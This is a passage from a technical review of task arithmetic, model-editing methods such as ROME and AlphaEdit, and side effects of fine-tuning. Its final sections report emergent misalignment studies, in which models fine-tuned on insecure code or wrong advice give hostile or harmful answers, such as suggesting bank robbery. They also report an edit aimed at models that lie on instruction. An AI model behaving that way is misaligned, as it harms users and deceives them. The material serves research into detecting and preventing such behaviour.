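Researchers have studied large changes more thoroughly for task vectors. A task vector τ is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding ατ to the original weights gives the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1, so α sets the size of the change. In task arithmetic, people add several task vectors to one model to combine skills, or subtract one to remove a skill.

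This works well only if each vector leaves the other tasks alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this property weight disentanglement. For tasks with no inputs in common, a network has it over a given range of scalings if

f(x, W + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x, W + αₜτₜ) when x belongs to task t, and

f(x, W + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x, W) when x belongs to none of the tasks.

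Each vector is a narrow change that stays narrow when combined with the others. The definition allows the outputs within a task to depend on α in any way, so the network doesn't have to be linear. It also doesn't require the outputs to be correct.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that weight disentanglement is the only condition task arithmetic needs, although they point out that the two properties are equivalent. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, object that the concept describes the desired outcome without explaining what causes it.

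To measure how far a network departs from the definition, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take two tasks and compare the model with both vectors added to the models with only one. The disentanglement error ξ(α₁, α₂) is the sum of two shares:

- the share of task 1 inputs whose top answer differs between W + α₁τ₁ and W + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂
- the share of task 2 inputs whose top answer differs between W + α₂τ₂ and W + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂

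For example, if adding the second vector flips 4% of the answers on task 1 and adding the first flips 6% of the answers on task 2, the error is 0.10. The maximum error is 2.

Plotting the error for many values of α₁ and α₂ gives a map with the original model at the centre. Along the horizontal axis, where α₂ = 0, the first share is zero and the second is the fraction of task 2 answers that change when only task 1's vector is added. Each axis therefore shows how one vector alone affects the other task as its multiplier varies over positive and negative values. The rest of the map shows the error when both vectors are added, including the effect of any interaction between them.

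Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues drew these maps for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, after fine-tuning it on tasks such as recognising cars, textures and traffic signs. They used 2,048 test inputs per task and 20 evenly spaced scalings from −3 to 3 for each vector. An odd number of scalings is better for reading the axes because it includes zero. The error was low in a small region around the original model and rose when both scalings exceeded 1. This fits the common finding that task arithmetic works best with scalings below 1.

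The error counts only flips, so the low-error region is larger than the region where the outputs stay the same. A low error also doesn't mean the model still works, since the models being compared could give the same wrong answers.

### Why linearised fine-tuning widens the low-error region

A linearised model replaces the network with its first-order approximation at the original weights, so a weight change δ moves the output at x by exactly ∇f(x) · δ. The errors that make local predictions fail can't occur, because the model has no higher-order terms, its units can't switch as the weights move, and the effects of different directions add up. Adding α₂τ₂ moves the output on a task 1 input by α₂∇f(x) · τ₂, whatever α₁ is. If ∇f(x) · τ₂ is small, the output stays nearly the same over a wide range of α₂, and if it is zero, changing α₂ has no effect on the output.

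Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested linearisation by putting ordinary task vectors into the linearised model and, separately, by fine-tuning the linearised model itself. Both versions had much larger low-error regions than the ordinary network. The table gives results for the smallest CLIP model they tested, averaged over eight tasks. For the last column, they subtracted one task vector at a time while keeping at least 95% of the original accuracy on ImageNet.

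| Model | Accuracy with all eight vectors added | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 48.4% | – | 48.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary vectors in the linearised model | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

With ordinary vectors, the linearised model kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy than the ordinary model did, but its single-task accuracy was lower. Fine-tuning the linearised model made up most of that difference.

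Linearisation alone doesn't prevent interference between tasks, because the dot products still have to be small. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the same design from random starting weights, ordinary fine-tuning reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks but only 5.5% after adding the vectors. The linearised version fell from 27.8% to 3.8%. Both combined models did about as well as guessing, so low interference between tasks comes from pretraining.

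The tangent kernel may explain this. Fine-tuning a linearised model changes its output at x by a weighted sum of the kernel values between x and the training inputs, so the output at x stays the same if all those values are zero. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that, in the pretrained CLIP model, the parts of the kernel used to learn a task on aerial photographs were concentrated on those photographs and much weaker on pictures of cars. The separation was much less clear in a randomly initialised model.

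Linearisation has drawbacks. Running a linearised model takes two to three times as much computation, and training it takes about twice as much memory. Its accuracy on single tasks is usually lower, which can outweigh the gain from reduced interference. In a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, linearised fine-tuning kept 66.1% of single-task accuracy after the vectors were added, compared with 52.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its combined accuracy was still lower, at 41.8% compared with 54.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit also applies only while the model stays linearised, because adding the same vectors to the ordinary network brings back the higher-order terms and interactions.

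Linearised fine-tuning helps less in larger models. It improved the accuracy with all eight vectors by 5.1 points in the smallest CLIP model that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested and by 3.4 points in the largest. Larger models also had wider low-error regions without linearisation, plausibly because each of their weights has to change less to fit a task, which keeps the model closer to its linear approximation.

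### Training for smaller off-target effects

Fine-tuning only part of the network can achieve some of the benefits of linearisation with less computation. Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, fine-tuned just the four weight matrices in each attention layer of CLIP. Linearising these models changed their accuracy less than linearising fully fine-tuned ones, so their behaviour was closer to the first-order approximation. With all eight vectors added, attention-only fine-tuning gave the smallest model an accuracy of 78.4%, compared with 76.3% for linearised fine-tuning and 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

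But these results use the best scaling for each method. Porrello and colleagues also measured accuracy at a scaling of 1, where each vector has its full length. They compared existing methods with their own, which penalizes side effects during fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy at scaling 1 | Accuracy at best scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0% | 73.5% |
| Attention only | 22.5% | 78.2% |
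| Attention only, with penalty | 60.3% | 83.1% |
| Linearised | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| Linearised, with penalty | 85.8% | 86.0% |

At full size, the attention-only vectors left the model far below its original 48.4%. Their low interference at small scalings is therefore weak evidence of low interference at larger ones. A model may be nearly linear along each vector separately but not along their sum, which is 2.8 times as long as any one of them if the eight vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

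The penalty follows from the linearised model, in which adding ατ to the weights changes the output at x by α∇f(x) · τ. Averaging the square of this change over another task's inputs gives α²τᵀGτ, where G is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over those inputs. G doesn't depend on τ, so whoever holds the other task's data can compute G once and share it without sharing the data. Porrello and colleagues approximate G with K-FAC. They merge the K-FAC matrices for all the other tasks into one pair per layer so that the resources needed don't grow with the number of tasks.

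In a linearised model, an off-target effect grows in proportion to α, so halving its slope doubles the size of change at which it appears. Consistent with this, accuracy with the penalty stayed stable over a wide range when Porrello and colleagues swept the scalings from 0 to 2. The penalty also moved the predicted effects on other tasks' inputs towards zero.

For a medium-sized CLIP model, the matrices took up only about 550 MB, and compressing them to 70 MB lowered accuracy by about one point. On language tasks, the penalty raised the combined accuracy of T5-base, a text model, from 76.9% to 78.7%, while a method that used the other tasks' actual data reached 81.3%. The K-FAC approximation may therefore miss some interference in text models.

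Liu and colleagues enforce disentanglement without any information about the other tasks. For the weight change ΔW in each layer, they add the penalty

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. It is zero when the columns of ΔW are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. They argue that this also tends to make the vectors for different tasks perpendicular, and their measurements on CLIP show smaller overlaps between tasks. They also say that the penalty limits the length of the change. But the length it favours isn't small. For a matrix with 768 columns, it is about 28.

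In the largest CLIP model, the penalty raised the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with eight vectors from 84.1% to 88.2%. The share of the single-task models' accuracy that the combined model kept rose from 89.2% to 100.1%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a near-total absence of interference. The penalty improved the combined models, but it also appears to have made the single-task models worse, so part of the rise came from having less accuracy to keep. Dividing the combined accuracy by the share kept suggests that the single-task models averaged about 94% without the penalty and 88% with it. In the smallest model, the same estimate falls from 91% to 78%.

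### Inputs that belong to none of the tasks

The disentanglement error ξ tests only part of the definition, because it compares answers only on the inputs of the two tasks. The definition also requires the outputs to stay the same on inputs outside all the tasks. Suppose the vectors for cars and traffic signs don't change the model's answers on each other's images but do change how it labels birds. The error would be zero, even though both vectors could affect many inputs outside their tasks.

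One could cover this case by adding a third set of inputs, unrelated to either task, and measuring the share whose top answer differs between W and W + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂. Subtracting a task vector while checking ImageNet accuracy is a similar test, but it deliberately allows a 5% loss, and accuracy can stay the same when some answers become wrong and others become right. In the smallest CLIP model, task vectors from ordinary and linearised fine-tuning both used most of this allowance, lowering ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 60.7% and 60.8% respectively.

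Porrello and colleagues did better on the same test. They reduced average accuracy on the subtracted tasks to 3.4% while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.4%. However, their penalty appears to have used curvature statistics from ImageNet. If so, the result shows that the penalty can protect a known set of inputs, but not whether it protects inputs that weren't used to compute those statistics.

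Liu and colleagues include inputs outside the tasks in their definition, but they mainly analyze inputs within the tasks and say that similar logic covers the others. Their argument for the penalty relies on the gradient at an input pointing in roughly the same direction as the vector for that input's task. An input that belongs to no task has no such vector, so this step doesn't carry over directly.

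### Directions go stale as the weights move

A size sweep moves in a straight line from the original weights, whereas training takes a curved path, and a direction that was useful at the start may no longer be useful after many steps. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured this in a transformer with about 500,000 weights, trained to copy, reverse and sort digits and to do modular addition. They continued training on one task until the network got much worse at another, then trained on the original mixture of tasks for up to 100 steps to recover the lost ability.

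They collected gradients for a task from many small batches and kept the few directions that accounted for most of the variation. These directions form a plane, meaning here a flat space with a few dimensions. They then compared the plane at the start of recovery with the plane at later steps, using an overlap score that is 1 for identical planes and 0 for perpendicular ones. Over 100 steps, the overlap fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17 in three runs. Before the forgetting, the planes for different tasks overlapped by 0.11 on average. If the two measures are comparable, a task's plane ended up almost as far from where it started as the planes for different tasks were from each other.

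Restricting training to an old plane also made it less effective. Unrestricted recovery brought accuracy on the forgotten sorting task to 30%. Accuracy reached 10% when Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko kept only the part of each gradient that lay in the plane from the start of recovery, and 7% when they used the plane from before the forgetting. They found a similar pattern with LoRA adapters on GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. The plane from the start of recovery contained about 15% of the weight change that restored the task, while the directions of the first ten training steps contained about 77%.

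This drift doesn't show directly that the directions began to affect different inputs. The planes come from gradients of the loss, which depend on both the network's current errors and how its outputs change with the weights. The errors change quickly during recovery, so the gradients could rotate even if each direction kept affecting the same inputs. Repeating the measurement with gradients of the outputs would distinguish between the two explanations.

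The same experiment does show that a small initial overlap does not prevent forgetting once the weights have moved far. Some pairs of tasks had planes with an overlap below 0.10, yet 10,000 steps of training on one task caused severe forgetting of another. Across the runs, accuracy on the worst-affected task fell by 56 to 95 percentage points.

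## Checking an edit to a single fact or behaviour

The overlap between directions also determines the side effects of editing a single fact. For the best-known kind of edit, a short formula gives the side effect on any other input, at least in the layer where the weights change.

### How a rank-one edit rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Each layer of a transformer contains a small two-stage network, and ROME treats the second weight matrix W in one of these networks as a memory. The input to W is a key k, which represents a subject such as the Space Needle. The output Wk is a value, which carries facts about that subject. To change a fact, ROME changes W so that the same key gives a new value.

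Meng and colleagues looked for the right layer by adding noise to the subject's name and then restoring the model's internal states one at a time. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. An edit then takes three steps:

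1. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random prefixes, and average the activations entering W at the last token of the name. This gives the key k.
2. Use gradients to find a value v that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty on changes to the prediction after "[subject] is a" helps to preserve what kind of thing the subject is.
3. Replace W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

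Here C is the covariance of the keys, computed as the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. K-FAC also uses this matrix. Multiplying W′ by k gives v, as intended. The change has rank one, like the emoticon edit.

### How much of the change leaks to other inputs

Multiplying the same weight change by another key k′ gives

(W′ − W)k′ = (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The first factor is the shift meant for the edited fact, and the rest is the leak, the share of that shift that k′ receives. If C is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, the leak equals their dot product, so a key whose dot product with the edited key is 0.1 receives 10% of the shift. Whether this changes the model's answer depends on the later layers and the margin between the top answers.

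The covariance C reduces the edit's unintended effect on other inputs along common directions. Suppose k = (1, 1) and C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so that the first coordinate is typically three times as large as the second in ordinary text.

| Other key | Leak if we ignore C | Leak with C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along the common direction | 50% | 10% |
| (0, 1), along the rare direction | 50% | 90% |

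Of all the changes to W that map k to v, ROME's causes the smallest average squared shift in the layer's output on ordinary text, partly by allowing larger shifts for unusual keys. If all keys had length 1 and were spread evenly over n dimensions, the output for another key would typically shift 1/√n as much as the output for k, or 2% as much for 2,500 dimensions. Real keys cluster, so the outputs for related subjects should shift more.

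### The standard scores

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts for testing edits. Each comes with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original answer. For an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, a neighbour could be another Paris landmark. Researchers usually report three scores:

- success: the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the original one
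- paraphrase: the same share, measured on reworded prompts
- specificity: the share of neighbouring prompts for which the original answer is still more probable than the new one

They made 2,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, starting from the original weights each time.

| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
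| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

The unedited model has the best specificity, so the score means little without the other two scores. Specificity also depends on how close the neighbours are to the edited fact. Fine-tuning one layer of GPT-2 XL lowered accuracy only from 24.2% to 23.2% on the unrelated facts in zsRE, a question-answering dataset, but lowered specificity from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact's neighbours.

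All three CounterFact scores compare just two possible answers. A model that assigned probabilities at random would therefore score about 50% on each. A large shift in the rest of the output distribution might not affect any of the scores.

### Side effects that specificity misses

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found that ROME's side effects increase when the prompt mentions the edited subject. After they edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt also mentioned the Louvre. They measured this effect by putting a statement of the edited fact before each of CounterFact's neighbouring prompts. The results for GPT-J include MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads each edit over several layers.

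| Method | Specificity | Specificity with the edit stated first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The extra sentence also lowers the unedited model's score by 20 points, but it lowers ROME's by 46. The leak formula suggests that ROME loses more because naming the Louvre puts the edited key itself in the context, where it receives the full shift, and attention can then carry the new value to later words. The ranking of methods also reverses, with limited fine-tuning now ahead of both ROME and MEMIT.

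Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the unedited model over all possible next tokens. Stating the edit first made this divergence about five times as large for ROME and 11 times as large for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as large for limited fine-tuning. These ratios are more useful than the published values, which are around 0.00001. Those values are too small, because ROME moved the average gap between the probabilities of the two answers by 0.23, which requires an average KL divergence of at least 0.026 nats. They may be averages over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of sums, in which case ROME's divergence would be about 0.9 nats.

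### Answers that ought to change

Some changes on other inputs are desirable. If a model is edited to say that Lionel Messi has joined a team in another country, its answer about where he lives should change too. The relevant inputs therefore include questions about the consequences of the edited fact, as well as the edited prompt and its paraphrases. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests six kinds of related facts. The paper's running example is an edit that adds a sibling for the musician Prince.

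| Test | Question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | Yes |
| Composition through the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes |
| Composition through the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Alias | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Preservation | Who is another of Prince's siblings? | No |
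| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and test questions for which the model already knew the underlying facts. Average accuracy after editing the weights was only 38% to 66%, depending on the model and method. Edits carried over well to aliases, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting, but much less well to logical consequences. For ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. They suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them.

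The relation specificity test also shows a large off-target effect on other facts about the same subject. GPT-2 XL knew all the tested facts before a ROME edit, but answered only 37.6% of the questions about them correctly afterwards. Questions about one subject have nearly the same key, so the leak between them is close to 100%, and only the penalty in step 2 protects their answers. CounterFact's neighbour prompts are about different subjects, so its specificity score can't detect this damage.

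When a model failed a test after a ROME edit, it gave its old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases. In the rest, it gave a wrong or unrelated answer or a phrase such as "unknown". It worked better to leave the weights unchanged and begin the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. With LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model's answers often reflected the consequences of a fact in its prompt, but did so less often when the same fact was edited into its weights.

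Some newer methods are also designed to teach the model the consequences of a new fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduces each new fact through a story and trains the model to reason with it. Over five successive batches of edits, performance on the earlier batches declined modestly.

Counting every change from the original model as damage would penalise an edit for its correct consequences, so someone has to list those consequences before measuring the damage. RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edited one, so it doesn't check, for example, whether changing the model's answer for the capital of France also changes its answer for the population of Poland. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes side effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations.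 These correlations may not match what people consider related, so a list based only on human knowledge could miss some of the affected facts.

### Many edits to the same weights

A leak that is harmless after one edit can become serious after thousands. Suppose each edit leaks 0.02 of a shift to one unrelated key, and all the shifts have the same length. If the leaks point in random directions, 10,000 of them add up to about 0.02 × √10,000, or 2 full shifts. If they all point the same way, they add up to 200. The real total is probably in between. Even if only 1% of each leak points in a common direction, that part alone adds up to 2 full shifts.

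Edits also tend to enlarge the weight matrix. With C equal to the identity, one edit changes the squared norm of W by

(‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖²,

so the matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. The old value is itself a product of W, so it gets longer as W grows. If each new value is longer again by the same proportion, the growth compounds. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) concludes that the expected squared norm grows exponentially with the number of edits, and its measurements agree.

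In GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of one edited matrix from 105.5 to 20,946.7, according to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026). On Llama3-8B, *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that the norm grew more than tenfold with MEMIT, and that it rose with every edit. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that large cumulative weight changes over 2,000 editing steps were associated with lower MMLU scores, although growth alone doesn't prove damage. Taking earlier edits into account when calculating each new one kept the cumulative change smaller.

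Edits can damage a model gradually or suddenly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) traced some sudden collapses to single ROME edits that ruined the model even when applied to an unedited model. These edits moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as ordinary edits. Comparing the length of each weight change with those of earlier edits would catch such cases before they do harm.

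Repeated edits to one subject are particularly hard because their keys are so similar. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for such edits, but the method's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

### Projecting the change away from other keys

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to stop an edit from changing a layer's output for a chosen set of keys (the layer's input vectors). They computed keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looked for directions orthogonal to all of these keys, which are the eigenvectors of the keys' covariance with an eigenvalue of zero. If P is the projection onto these directions, Pk₀ = 0 for every preserved key k₀. Replacing a weight change Δ with ΔP therefore does not change the layer's output for the preserved keys, however large Δ is.

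For a single edit without further penalties, the leak becomes (kᵀPk′) / (kᵀPk), which is ROME's formula with P in place of C⁻¹. In one example, every preserved key has a third coordinate of zero, and the edited key is (0.6, 0, 0.8).

| Other key | Leak without projection | Leak with projection |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), preserved | 60% | 0% |
| (0, 0, 1), outside the preserved set | 80% | 125% |

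The projected change has to be 25% longer to have the same effect on the edited key, so it disturbs the unprotected direction more. The edit could therefore disturb a rare fact missing from the 100,000 more than it would without the projection. If the edited key lay entirely within the preserved directions, no projected change could alter its value.

In practice, few eigenvalues are exactly zero. AlphaEdit treats those up to 0.01 as zero, so it protects even the preserved keys only approximately. It also penalises the size of each change and its effect on the keys of earlier edits. Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with other methods after 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B.

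| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

With ROME and MEMIT, specificity fell to chance level. AlphaEdit did far better, but its specificity still fell by 22 points, so the theoretical guarantee for preserved keys did not cover many of the neighbouring facts.

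### Where editing stands in 2026

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) independently confirmed these three scores at 2,000 edits in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, then continued the test to 10,000.

| Edits | Llama3-8B: success | Llama3-8B: specificity | GPT-J: success | GPT-J: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
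| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

At 5,000 edits, every score was close to the 50% expected from random probabilities. Suresh and Hariharan can't explain why GPT-J then recovered, and leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. The drop could be partly an artefact too, because GPT-J's scores on general benchmarks declined only gradually. Llama3-8B also got much worse on other benchmarks. By 10,000 edits, its MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

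The edited models also wrote incoherent text at 2,000 edits, where the three scores matched the original paper's. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to how the released code handled batches of prompts. Working around this improved the unedited models' text, but the edited models' text remained incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether the remaining fault was in the code or the edits. Either way, the standard scores can't replace reading some of the generated text.

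AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% success and only a small drop in specificity, from 84.0% to 80.0%. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, with success rates of 48.9% and 45.3%. Gemma-2 rescales the output of the edited part of each layer, so the shift that reaches later layers may differ from the one AlphaEdit calculated.

Newer methods aim for much longer sequences of edits. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. In its examples, Llama-3-8B's outputs still reflect both early and recent edits after 20,000 edits, while AlphaEdit and other methods often failed. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests its method on up to two million edits and reports that several earlier methods scored near zero on Mistral-7B after about 20,000. Each paper is reporting on the method it proposes, and neither method has had a test like Suresh and Hariharan's.

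Other methods, surveyed in *HoReN* (2026), leave the original weights unchanged. They store each edit in an external memory and apply it only when a query matches. GRACE, for instance, applies an edit when the model's internal state falls within a fixed distance of a stored key. Off-target effects then come from false matches, so a test set should include queries that closely resemble the edited one.

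### Editing a behaviour by comparing two sets of prompts

A behaviour such as lying on request has no single key. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, instead compared activations on two sets of prompts. In one version, the target prompts instruct the model to answer 25 general-knowledge questions falsely, and the reference prompts ask for truthful answers to the same questions. For each number entering a weight matrix, they measured its typical size on the target prompts, t, and on the reference prompts, r. They then scored each weight w by

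|w| × (0.27t − 0.73r),

which is positive only if t is more than about 2.7 times r. The edit selects the top 4% of weights in each matrix and shrinks them, deletes them or reverses their signs. Most of the selected weights are close to zero and only fill the quota. The edit's effect comes from the 0.1% to 0.8% of weights whose inputs pass the threshold.

If the edit uses only weights with positive scores, the largest change it could cause in a layer's output on reference prompts is at most 37% of the largest it could cause on target prompts. The actual changes can exceed this ratio because the weights' contributions can cancel out. For example, if two selected weights contribute 1 and −1 to an output on target prompts but 0.3 each on reference prompts, deleting both has no effect on the target output but changes the reference output by 0.6. The bound also holds only if the layer's inputs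 stay the same, but the edit changes many layers at once.

When five models were instructed to deceive, the edit raised their average rate of honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9%. A control edit to random weights of similar size changed the rate of lying by only 0.3 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit shifted the output throughout a false answer, with a KL divergence still at 1.9 nats for tokens 4 to 24, but did not change honest answers after the first token.

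Performance on other tasks fell more than this suggests. MMLU accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 points, and by 8.4 in Llama. In a test on questions that the original models had answered correctly, accuracy fell by 12.9 points, compared with 3.4 for the random control. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, the average loss was 6.2 points. These losses occurred even though Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues had rejected any edit that raised perplexity by more than 15%.

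The edit also reduced compliance with legitimate requests for fiction, role-play and counterfactuals by 8 to 29 points in four models, mostly because the models corrected the false statements they had been asked to write. Edits built from fiction prompts reduced lying by 22.2 points, compared with 13.5 for edits built from explicit instructions to lie. The selected weights therefore seem to help a model follow any instruction to state something false, whether or not the purpose is to deceive. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose using a wider range of reference prompts to make the edit more selective.

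## Checking a fine-tuned model for effects outside its training task

ROME and AlphaEdit both include a term that limits what an edit does to other inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such term. It adjusts the weights to lower

L(W) = average over the training examples of −log p(desired output | input),

and this average doesn't depend on the output for any input outside the training data. A model trained only on medical questions can therefore change its answers about history without raising its training loss.

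An example with two weights shows why training may favour a change that also affects unrelated inputs. Suppose weight a affects every input, weight b affects only the training inputs, and both start at zero. The output moves by 2a + 0.5b on a training input and by 2a on an unrelated input. The task requires the training outputs to rise by 1.

| Solution | a | b | Length of the change | Movement on unrelated inputs |
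|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| General | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

All three solutions fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent puts most of the change into a because the training outputs are four times as sensitive to a as to b. The tangent kernel predicts the resulting side effect, since K(x′, x) / K(x, x) is 4/4.25, or about 0.94.

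### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) repeated Betley and colleagues' experiment with the same data. In the standard test, the model answers eight open-ended questions many times with random sampling. A second language model scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Drake and Eberstadt report that Betley and colleagues found about 20% misaligned answers with GPT-4o, about 50% with the newer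 GPT-4.1 and 4.7% with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In their own replication on the Qwen model, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3% to 10.1%.

The main control is a model trained on secure code that answers the same requests as the insecure code. When Drake and Eberstadt trained LoRA adapters on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, insecure code led to 3.3 percentage points more misaligned answers than secure code (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.3). Training on code in general therefore doesn't explain the effect.

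In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the result to other subjects. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, then fine-tuned copies of the model on each set. In every field, the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, unlike those trained on correct answers. One copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini, even though the only training signal was a score that rewarded wrong answers.

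The effect can be much larger than in the Qwen experiments. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned responses from 0% to 40.7%.

### What the percentages measure

If a model's misaligned rate over eight questions is 20%, each question could produce a misaligned answer 20% of the time, or two questions could do so 80% of the time and the other six never. The effective number of affected questions is eight in the first case and two in the second, so the 20% rate isn't the share of inputs that the change affects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, so a rate for each question is more informative than the average.

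The questions are also far from a random sample. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts that might elicit bad behaviour, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. These prompts are good for detecting misalignment, but the rate of misaligned answers to them can't be used to estimate the rate for requests for recipes or translations.

The same change to a model's weights can look narrow by one measure and broad by another. When Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct instead of training an adapter, training on insecure code led to only 0.3% misaligned answers, which is a narrow change by that measure. But models trained on code, secure or insecure, often answered the eight questions with code instead of prose. Across their experiments with different numbers of trainable weights, the share of prose answers fell from about 80% to 12%, which is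 a very broad change when measured by format.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original reveals this effect, because that comparison measures the total effect of fine-tuning. Comparing it with a control trained on secure code isolates the effect of the flaws in the code, so it doesn't reveal a habit that the control also has.

### Low-rank changes can still be broad

Changing only a few weights can affect nearly every input, as the critical weight in Llama-7B shows. LoRA limits the rank of its update to each weight matrix, but even a rank-one update uvᵀ can affect every input whose activations aren't perpendicular to v.

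*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner, Soligo and colleagues consistently induced emergent misalignment with rank-one adapters in only a few layers, in models with as few as half a billion weights. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at four ranks, sampled 800 answers from each model, and found that low ranks could even make the change broader.

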